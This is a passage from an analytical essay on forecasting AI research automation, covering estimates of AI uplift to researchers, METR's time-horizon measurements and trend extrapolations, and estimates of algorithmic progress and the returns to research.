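| Anthropic's staff surveys, September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.25x to 4x | 2 months; 3.5 as AI Futures Project corrects it | 8 months; 15 |
| Code merged at Anthropic, late 2025 to spring 2026, by Kwa's square-root rule | 1.6x to 2.8x | 3.6 months | 15 months |
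| METR's Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 pilot | 1.8x between the two models | At most 4.7 months | At most 20 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 7 months | 29 months |
| Same survey, forecast to March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | 21 months | 87 months |

The three fastest rows all concern Anthropic's models, and the first two concern its own staff. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally from February 2026, before outsiders did, so its staff may have seen faster growth than METR's respondents. Growth in code output also slowed. Output per person was 2.5x the old level in late 2025, 5.8x in the next quarter and 8x in the one after, so the doubling time over the last quarter alone was eight months.

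### Kwa against the AI Futures forecasters

In February 2026, when the AI Futures Model still relied on time horizons alone, Kwa proposed uplift as the better basis for forecasts. Kwa considered time horizon too poorly defined to determine the growth factor that could delay the Automated Coder to 2049, and argued that even rough estimates of uplift could give "much tighter confidence intervals".

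One of the AI Futures forecasters doubted this in a public discussion of the post. The forecaster said they had very little evidence about present uplift or its trend, and that the S-shaped curve was an assumption. They also said that replacing uplift with the automation fraction wouldn't help, because nobody could measure that fraction any better. The two sides agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026, but they may not have agreed on how likely this was.

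Kwa replied with a backtest. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, which implies an uplift of 1.25x, and that uplift a year later was 1.6x, which implies 37.5%. The log-odds of automation then rose by 0.88 in a year, from −1.39 to −0.51. Reaching 95% requires a further rise of 3.46, to 2.94, which at the same pace would take 3.9 years, until late 2029. Because 20% was an upper limit, the true pace could be faster but not slower. Kwa concluded that existing guesses about uplift were already evidence against dates as late as 2049.

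The 1.6x was an out-of-date figure from the AI Futures Project's website, and the forecasters' median was 1.8x. With a median of 1.8x, 95% automation arrives in September 2028. Since 95% automation corresponds to a 20x uplift, the threshold Kokotajlo later used, the backtest uses the three-parameter method with D estimated from two points. For uplift rising from 1.25x to 1.6x, D is 9.5 months.

| Uplift at the start of 2025 | Uplift at the start of 2026 | 95% automation, at constant slope |
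|---|---|---|
| 1.11x (10% of tasks) | 1.6x | Early 2028 |
| 1.25x (20%) | 1.8x | September 2028 |
| 1.25x (20%) | 1.6x | Late 2029 |
| 1.43x (30%) | 1.6x | 2036 |
| 1.25x (20%) | 1.3x | 2048 |

The last two rows support the sceptical side, since a forecaster who thinks AI was already more useful in early 2025, or had hardly improved a year later, can still get a date in the 2030s or 2040s from the same calculation. Kwa's two inputs were guesses, and nobody had hard data for either. METR's first trial found a slowdown, which makes the 30% row hard to believe. The 2048 row requires late-2025 AI to have been barely better than early-2025 AI, but METR's returning developers and its survey respondents both indicate otherwise. METR's survey medians, 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, give a date of August 2028.

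The forecasters adopted uplift in August and gave it the most weight of their three anchors. All three produced similar dates. The forecasters think an Automated Coder's uplift is much easier to specify than its time horizon, and that u − 1 follows an exponential more closely than time horizon does as effective compute grows, but they still think time horizon is easier to measure. Kwa seems to have been right about the threshold, since even an Automated Coder uplift of 100x would add only a year to Kokotajlo's 21 months. The doubts about the data were also justified, and the data have improved less than the method.

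Kwa's backtest assumes that the last tasks yield to extra effective compute as readily as the early ones did. If the remaining work is harder in a way that doesn't show up yet, for example because it requires choosing good experiments, the curve will flatten, and even perfect measurements of uplift so far would not reveal it.

### A better trial

Becker and colleagues listed several remedies when redesigning METR's experiment. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. Another is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most. A third is to randomise people instead of tasks. This also removes the choice of tasks, but makes it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI and requires more participants for the same precision.

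Comparing an older model with a newer one, as in METR's pilot, avoids most of the recruitment problem. A good trial inside an AI company could combine that comparison with a more representative set of tasks. Before the randomisation, managers or someone else who doesn't know which model each person will get would draw the tasks from the company's list of planned work. Participants would work until the result met a fixed standard, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which model was used. The experimenters would record people's active time separately from time spent waiting for agents.

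Such a trial needn't be very large. If people doing the same task typically differ in speed by a factor of about 2.2 (an SD of 0.8 in logs), a trial with two groups of 57 people would estimate a 1.8x ratio with a 95% interval of about 1.3x to 2.4x. At eight hours each, participants would spend 912 hours in total, less than half of one person's working year. Letting each participant do some tasks with each model would narrow the interval.

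Researchers could then chain the ratios, comparing each new model with the one before. Only the oldest comparison needs a group without any AI. To check surveys, METR suggests asking people how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. It also recommends asking managers, who can compare many people's output, about the value of the work.

These designs still measure tasks rather than research progress. Companies would need to check separately whether faster work on the listed tasks leads to better models, which also depend on research taste.

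### How much of the forecast it would settle

Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges are 1.3x to 4x for today's uplift, 10x to 40x for an Automated Coder's uplift, and 3 to 8 months for the doubling time. These ranges are close to the spread of the evidence above and centre on Kokotajlo's medians. If the errors in these three estimates are independent, the 80% interval for the wait for an Automated Coder is 9 to 39 months. The doubling time accounts for about 52% of the variance, today's uplift for 30%, the Automated Coder's uplift for 12%, and interactions among them for the rest.

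Current estimates of uplift are poor. Five of them for 2026 (the 1.4x and 2x from METR's survey, Greenblatt's 1.55x, Kwa's 2.5x and the 4x from Anthropic's staff) have a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the logarithm of u − 1, where u is the uplift, compared with 0.9 for the forecaster's own uncertainty. Some of that spread arises because the estimates mix serial with parallel uplift and coding with research. One more estimate of this quality would remove about 17% of the variance in the wait. A trial with half the error, which at 2x means knowing uplift to within about 20%, would remove 25%. Two such trials a year apart would also measure the doubling time, and would remove roughly half of the variance.

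But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder is November 2027, 21 months away, and waiting a year to run a second trial would push it to December 2027, after that date. Testing an old model and a new one at the same time avoids the wait, because both are available now. The eight-hour design could produce a first estimate of the doubling time within weeks of a company agreeing to take part.

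A good measurement of uplift could also reduce disagreement among forecasters. Greenblatt calls uplift a particularly tractable crux. Learning that serial uplift at Anthropic was 4x would cut Greenblatt's median wait for the Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3 years, mostly because it would mean AI was already closer to that milestone. Greenblatt guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if uplift turned out to be lower than they expect.

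Outsiders can run trials on released models, as METR did, but the forecasts concern researchers using unreleased models, and for those outsiders again depend on the companies. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Publishing an uplift ratio between two named models would reveal much less about a company's methods than publishing that evidence, so a company would have less reason to keep the ratio private.

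## Measuring the time horizons of AI agents

Measuring time horizons requires less cooperation from AI companies than measuring uplift does, because METR assembles the tasks itself and can test any model it has access to. *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the influence of METR's time-horizon chart, quotes the AI Futures Project calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

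### From timed people to a single number

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

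METR then gives each task to the AI agent six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.87, each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by about 45%, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours.

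An agent with a ten-hour horizon is predicted to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original test. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

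### The values and the change of test

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the method. They found a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then at the frontier, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the test, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

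| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of the 24-hour forecast within two months.

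The new test also changed the trend, although METR fitted the old and new trends to mostly the same models.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the oldest models' version 1.0 scores |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite added 73 tasks, deleted 15 and repaired some others. Under the new version, the estimated time horizons of two editions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so the estimate depends partly on which tasks are included. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

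In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the longest time horizons near 40 hours, already at the top of Cotra's January range.

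### Three unknowns in an extrapolation

Forecasting the date of an Automated Coder from this trend requires the present doubling time D, the time horizon H that an Automated Coder would have, and the doubling difficulty growth factor d. Getting from the present time horizon h to H takes n = log₂(H/h) doublings, and their total time is D(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). This is the formula used earlier to explain why changing d moved the first AI Futures Model's forecast between 2028 and 2049.

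Suppose frontier AI agents have a time horizon of 5 hours, as they did at the start of 2026, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 working years, or 250,000 hours. That is a 50,000-fold increase, or 15.6 doublings. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, the increase will take 7.2 years. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, it will take 5.1 years. If each takes 10% less, it will take 3.7 years.

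The same calculation from METR's November figures gives much shorter waits, and they differ less from each other.

| Growth factor (d) | 5 hours to 125 years, first doubling 5.5 months | 40 hours to 125 years, first doubling 3.6 months | 40 hours to 1 year, first doubling 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15.7 years | 7.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 7.2 years | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.95 | 5.1 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
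| 0.9 | 3.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

At the start of 2026, lowering the growth factor d from 1 to 0.9 brought the forecast forward by three and a half years. It now brings the forecast forward by about 19 months if the requirement is 125 working years, and by about four months if the requirement is one working year, Kokotajlo's more recent estimate. The growth factor has much less effect on the forecast than it did simply because the time horizons of frontier models have grown.

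### Must growth be faster than exponential?

The main argument for a growth factor below 1 concerns AI that outperforms people. Because people also fail at long tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with METR's human baselines instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. It defines AI's horizon as the task length at which AI's success curve crosses the human one. AI that beats people at every length has no crossing point, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

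In a hypothetical example, people's log-odds of success are 2 on a one-hour task (88%) and fall by 0.3 each time the task length doubles. AI's log-odds are 3 on a one-hour task (95%) but fall faster.

| Fall in AI's log-odds per doubling of length | Length at which AI and people are level | AI's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 hours | 32 hours |
| 0.4 | About 1,000 hours | About 180 hours |
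| 0.35 | About 1 million hours | About 380 hours |
| 0.3 | None, since AI is always ahead | About 1,000 hours |

Small, steady gains in AI's ability to keep going on long tasks push the crossing point to infinity. But the 50% horizon in the last column, which is the kind METR reports, rises only from 32 hours to about 1,000. In this example, an AI that is better than people at everything still has a finite 50% horizon, which ordinary exponential growth would reach. The argument holds for the crossing point, but it applies to METR's chart only if people's own success rate stays above 50% at every task length.

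Sceptics can also argue that an Automated Coder doesn't need to beat people on tasks of every length. The leading company would choose AI over its engineers once AI did better on the tasks that engineers do. Few of those are indivisible pieces of work lasting decades, and METR doesn't count a job that divides easily into independent parts as one long task. If the required time horizon is a year or less, the forecast date hardly depends on whether growth later becomes faster than exponential. The dispute over the growth factor is therefore largely a dispute over the required time horizon.

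METR's tests of the curve's shape favoured a plain exponential over both a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Those tests used models released up to March 2025, so they provide little evidence about the faster growth since then. METR rejected a curve that levels off, both because the data show no slowdown and because, when such a curve is fitted only to its early part, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

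### What more data of the same kind would settle

Each new model adds a data point to the time horizon trend, which helps most in estimating the current doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts, estimates based on few attempts, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

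If such an error affects all models equally, it changes forecast dates fairly little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to the steepness of the trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months.

The growth factor is far harder to estimate because it is a change in the doubling time. To detect it, a forecaster has to compare the doubling times in the earlier and later halves of the data. Each half has half the models over half the period, so its doubling time is nearly three times as uncertain as the one for the whole series, and the comparison combines both errors. If the errors are treated as independent, the version 1.1 data since 2023 determine the ratio of the later doubling time to the earlier one only to within a factor of about 2.3 either way. Horizons doubled 6.5 times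 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so a growth factor of 0.95 would make that ratio 0.85 and one of 0.9 would make it 0.71, neither of which is distinguishable from 1 with these data.

Distinguishing 0.95 from 1 would take about twice as many doublings on a consistent test. By then the frontier time horizon would be about three working months. At the present pace, that happens in late 2027, around Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder.

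A clear bend in the trend would have more than one explanation. The growth factor describes the effort each doubling takes, while the chart shows calendar time. If AI speeds up research, doublings come sooner for the same effort, while slower growth in compute would delay them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), adds that the faster progress METR found at Anthropic stands out only when unreleased models are included. METR's public chart leaves out most of those models, so it could miss a bend that is already there.

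Equal steps on the logarithmic time scale may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was at the start of this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at an hour, was past it. The early part of the trend therefore overstates progress, and a straight line since 2023 could hide a real acceleration. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off somewhere between a week and a year.

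Adding more points to the chart would not determine H, the required horizon. The chart shows which tasks AI can do, but H depends on how well AI must perform such tasks before a company would do without its engineers.

### The ceiling of the test

A test can estimate an agent's time horizon only if the agent fails some of the tasks. Under a logistic model, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. A task the agent completes 98% of the time carries about a thirteenth as much information as one it completes half the time, so adding more short tasks helps little.

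By early 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) described even its expanded test as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

The analyst's choices also matter more near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but barely changed most other models' 50% horizons. METR also suspected that noise in the human times inflates frontier horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out an effect anywhere from zero to 60%. Such errors affect the newest models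 most, so they distort the slope of the trend as well as its level.

Longer tasks would make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but someone has to find out how long those tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five. In a discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter said that collecting even incomplete human times for two of METR's collections of tasks had already taken several researcher-years, and expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length.

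The arithmetic supports the commenter. If three people each attempt a task that takes a working year, at $100 an hour, their pay comes to $600,000, not counting failed attempts. The results also arrive a year later, by which time the frontier time horizon will have doubled more than three times. METR's November update relies mostly on estimated human times, according to Faisal, which is probably the only affordable choice. These estimates may be biased, and the bias would grow with task length. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which only METR has the data to check. If abler people attempted the harder tasks, their times are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

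### From test tasks to real work

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and the human times are for people new to the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and also when METR's reviewers judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

AI companies have begun to publish time horizons for their own staff's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with the METR trend's predictions for the same models, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to fill gaps. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

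Some of that difference may come from tasks that are impossible however long the agent works, an objection that Naam lists among the replies. Such tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of real requests are impossible, for example because someone left out a necessary file, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the k of 0.87 used above, that alone shrinks the 80% horizon fivefold. If the gap is 33-fold, a factor of nearly seven would remain unexplained.

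Direct tests of professional work also find a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an account of tests at Epoch AI, Hong (2026) reports that six models tried real tasks from the institute's own staff and that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In METR's November update, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. No design was good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

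If the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work is constant, it affects a forecast through H, the horizon an Automated Coder needs. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. A forecaster starting from METR's 40 hours should add that time if H is one year on real work, but not if H is one year on METR's kind of task. A growing gap would be more serious, because real-work horizons would then be doubling more slowly than METR's trend suggests. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than that trend implies. Four months of data from one company are too little to replace the 3.6-month doubling time, but they are enough to cast doubt on whether it applies to research.

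### What a better figure would be worth

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 40 hours and gives the doubling time an 80% range of 2.9 to 4.5 months. The forecaster also treats all growth factors from 0.9 to 1 as equally likely and spreads the requirement evenly on a log scale from one working month to 100 working years. The requirement then accounts for about 72% of the variance in the wait, the doubling time for 17%, and the growth factor for 6%, with interactions making up the rest. If the forecaster had started from 5 hours with the same ranges, the growth factor would have accounted for 16%. It would account for more if the forecaster allowed factors above 1.

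A new round of horizon measurements that estimated the doubling time with the same uncertainty as the forecaster's present estimate would remove about half of that 17%. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to measure a new model, which is still quick, and the measurements remain useful for checking that the trend hasn't broken. But a study that estimated the required horizon only to within a factor of four (an SD of two doublings) would remove about half the variance in the whole forecast.

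The most promising way to estimate the time horizon required for a 20x coding uplift is to measure uplift and time horizon for the same models. On Kokotajlo's median figures, coding uplift rises from 2x today to 20x in 21 months. By then, horizons doubling every 3.6 months would have grown from 40 hours to about 2,400, or 1.2 working years, which is close to Kokotajlo's separate guess of one year. If today's uplift is 4x instead, the required horizon is about three working months, and if it is 1.2x, about 11 years.

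This range is still wide, but on a log scale it is about half as wide as the forecaster's. The method assumes that the relation between horizons and uplift stays the same over several more doublings, which is no safer than assuming that either trend continues. Access is also a problem again, because METR can measure the horizons of public models on its own, but horizons on researchers' actual work have to come from the companies. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

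## Measuring algorithmic progress and the returns to research

Uplift and time horizons measure what AI can do for researchers. A forecaster also needs to know how quickly research improves AI. This involves both the current growth rate of software efficiency, which Kwa puts at 5x a year, and how that rate would change with more researchers or compute. People often confuse the two, but a company could know its current rate exactly without knowing whether doubling its research staff would raise it to 7x or 10x a year.

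### How fast software efficiency is growing

To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, researchers need the training compute, capability, and release date of many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, describes two ways to combine these data. Some researchers pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to the decline. Others fit one equation that relates capability to compute and release date across all the models.

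Software efficiency is a residual, the gain in ability that growth in compute doesn't account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope that works out to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 10x increase in compute. The frontier was rising by 15 points a year in August 2026, which implies that effective compute was growing 10x a year. If training compute was growing 2.6x a year, software efficiency was growing 3.9x. If training compute was growing 5x, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models, software efficiency was growing 2x. Data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so outsiders can't easily choose between these figures.

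Many forecasts started from Epoch researchers' 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3x a year in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most later estimates are higher, including the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Lifland's judgment in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. The highest is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them.

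| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in software efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch researchers, 2024 | Pre-training | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6x (2x to 50x); 10x or 20x by other methods |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | Pre-training and post-training | 6.3x |
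| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The choice of benchmark explains some of the spread. Lifland found gains of roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year on text prediction and two widely used exam-style tests, whereas Scher used a composite index of model ability. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, though Ho thinks only slightly.

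Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, explains more of the difference. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, while Lifland and Ho both allowed for it in their higher figures. Early reasoning models gave an efficiency gain of about 10x on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares that gain to the one from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Nobody outside the AI companies can convert this gain into a yearly rate, because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for post-training.

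Scher's figure measures how fast developers catch up with a level of ability that someone has already reached. A developer can do this by training a small model on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute, so the saving counts as software progress even though the small model does nothing new. Forecasting when AI will first reach some level requires the rate of software progress at the frontier, which could be much lower.

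Prices can mislead in the same way. A company can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, so the price of a given benchmark score can fall faster than the compute needed to train for it. Prices also fall because of competition and better chips. *The Price of Progress* attributes only about a 3x yearly fall in price to algorithms, after restricting the comparison to open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. Kwa's model assumes that training and running efficiency improve at the same rate, so it doesn't capture the difference between them.

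Differences between companies can also look like progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold gain, or about 244 million-fold. Fitting one equation to all the models avoids this error but usually assumes that every company has equally good software on a given date. Ho reports that Parker Whitfill objects to this assumption because it could make estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

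### Old ideas that pay off more at scale

The gain from an innovation may also depend on how much compute the developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared small models trained with and without published innovations. A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, close to the 2024 estimate for a decade. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a log scale.

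If the extrapolation holds, companies got much of their measured software progress by applying an old idea with more compute. Training compute grows 4.5x a year, so an advantage that grows 2.6x with each tenfold increase in compute raises measured efficiency 1.9x a year without any new discovery. Slower compute growth would then slow software progress too, and a forecaster who projects the two separately would miss this.

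The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Ho also points out that AI has improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which better training data explains more easily than scale does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and looked for such methods. With compute fixed, researchers might look for other kinds of methods.

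### From growth rates to beta

In Kwa's equation, β determines how fast research output must grow to keep software improving 5x a year. Output must grow 1.6x a year if β is 0.3, and 4.3x a year if β is 0.9.

Economists more often quote the return to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Suppose that

$$\frac{S'}{S} = Q^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

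where Q is research input, a mix of staff and compute weighted by spending, and λ is below 1 if parallel teams duplicate each other's work. If S'/S has stayed constant, Q^λ and S^β must have grown equally fast. With g standing for growth rates in logs, this gives

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_Q}$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research input both grew about 3x a year, so r is 1. A different estimate of software progress would change both r and β.

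| Software growth per year, with research input tripling | r | β, if λ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5x | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Kwa draws β from 0.3 to 1 but starts every simulation with software growing 5x a year. With these inputs, a β of 1 fits steady growth of only 2.7x a year, so simulations with that value start at a pace they can't sustain. A forecaster who learns that software is growing faster than expected should also lower their β, and both changes make the forecast date earlier.

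The return to research also determines whether progress could keep accelerating with staff and compute held constant. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if uplift rose from nothing to 4x between the two models, the gain was only 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger. Their threshold assumes that software grows 3x a year. If it grows 10x a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point exceeds it. If uplift reached only 2x, the gain was about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either growth rate.

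### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) builds on Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and estimates the return to research labour in a future where AI does all AI research and compute stops growing. It starts with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and then adjusts that figure in several steps.

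| Adjustment | Return to research labour |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to develop methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are judgments. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. But the factor of 9/16 behind the fifth row is the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median.

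Forethought's median corresponds to a β of 0.25, which is below Kwa's range, but the two models measure software in different units. Forethought counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, because it makes AI both cheaper and more capable. In Kwa's units, 0.25 becomes about 0.5, which is within the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives these effects separate exponents, one for how much more research a chip can do and one for how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Data on training efficiency can't show how much of a gain goes to each effect.

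*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced those estimates, write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

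### Why the historical data fit so many answers

Research staff, experiment compute and software efficiency have all grown together at fairly steady rates, so the historical data mostly show how they grow together. With staff growing 2x a year, compute 2.6x and software 5x, any set of exponents fits if

$$\alpha \ln 2 + \zeta \ln 2.6 = \beta \ln 5$$

where α is the exponent on labour and ζ the exponent on compute. The four sets below all fit, but they disagree about what happens when AI multiplies research labour.

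| α | ζ | β | Pace with ten times the labour | Years until AI can do 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.3x | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.8x | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.2x | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 6.3x | 3.4 |

The last column comes from running Kwa's equations forward from a point where AI can do half of the tasks and is 6 OOMs from doing 99%, with staff and compute growing at the same rates throughout. β barely changes from row to row, but the wait varies by almost two years and the effect of extra labour by a factor of five. Historical growth therefore provides the least information about α, the exponent that matters most once AI supplies much of the labour.

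Doubling or halving all three exponents would fit the data equally well. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why their size would still matter. Two factories make twice as many goods as one, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. If a million AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, progress speeds up far less than you would expect from their number.

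Even the growth of research input is uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth continued for a year, the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate would fall to about 0.6 if this compute made up 10% of research spending, or to about 0.9 if it made up 1%. No public data show which percentage is closer.

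Kwa's formula also assumes that extra labour always helps, however little compute each researcher has. A more general formula, with both inputs measured relative to today, is

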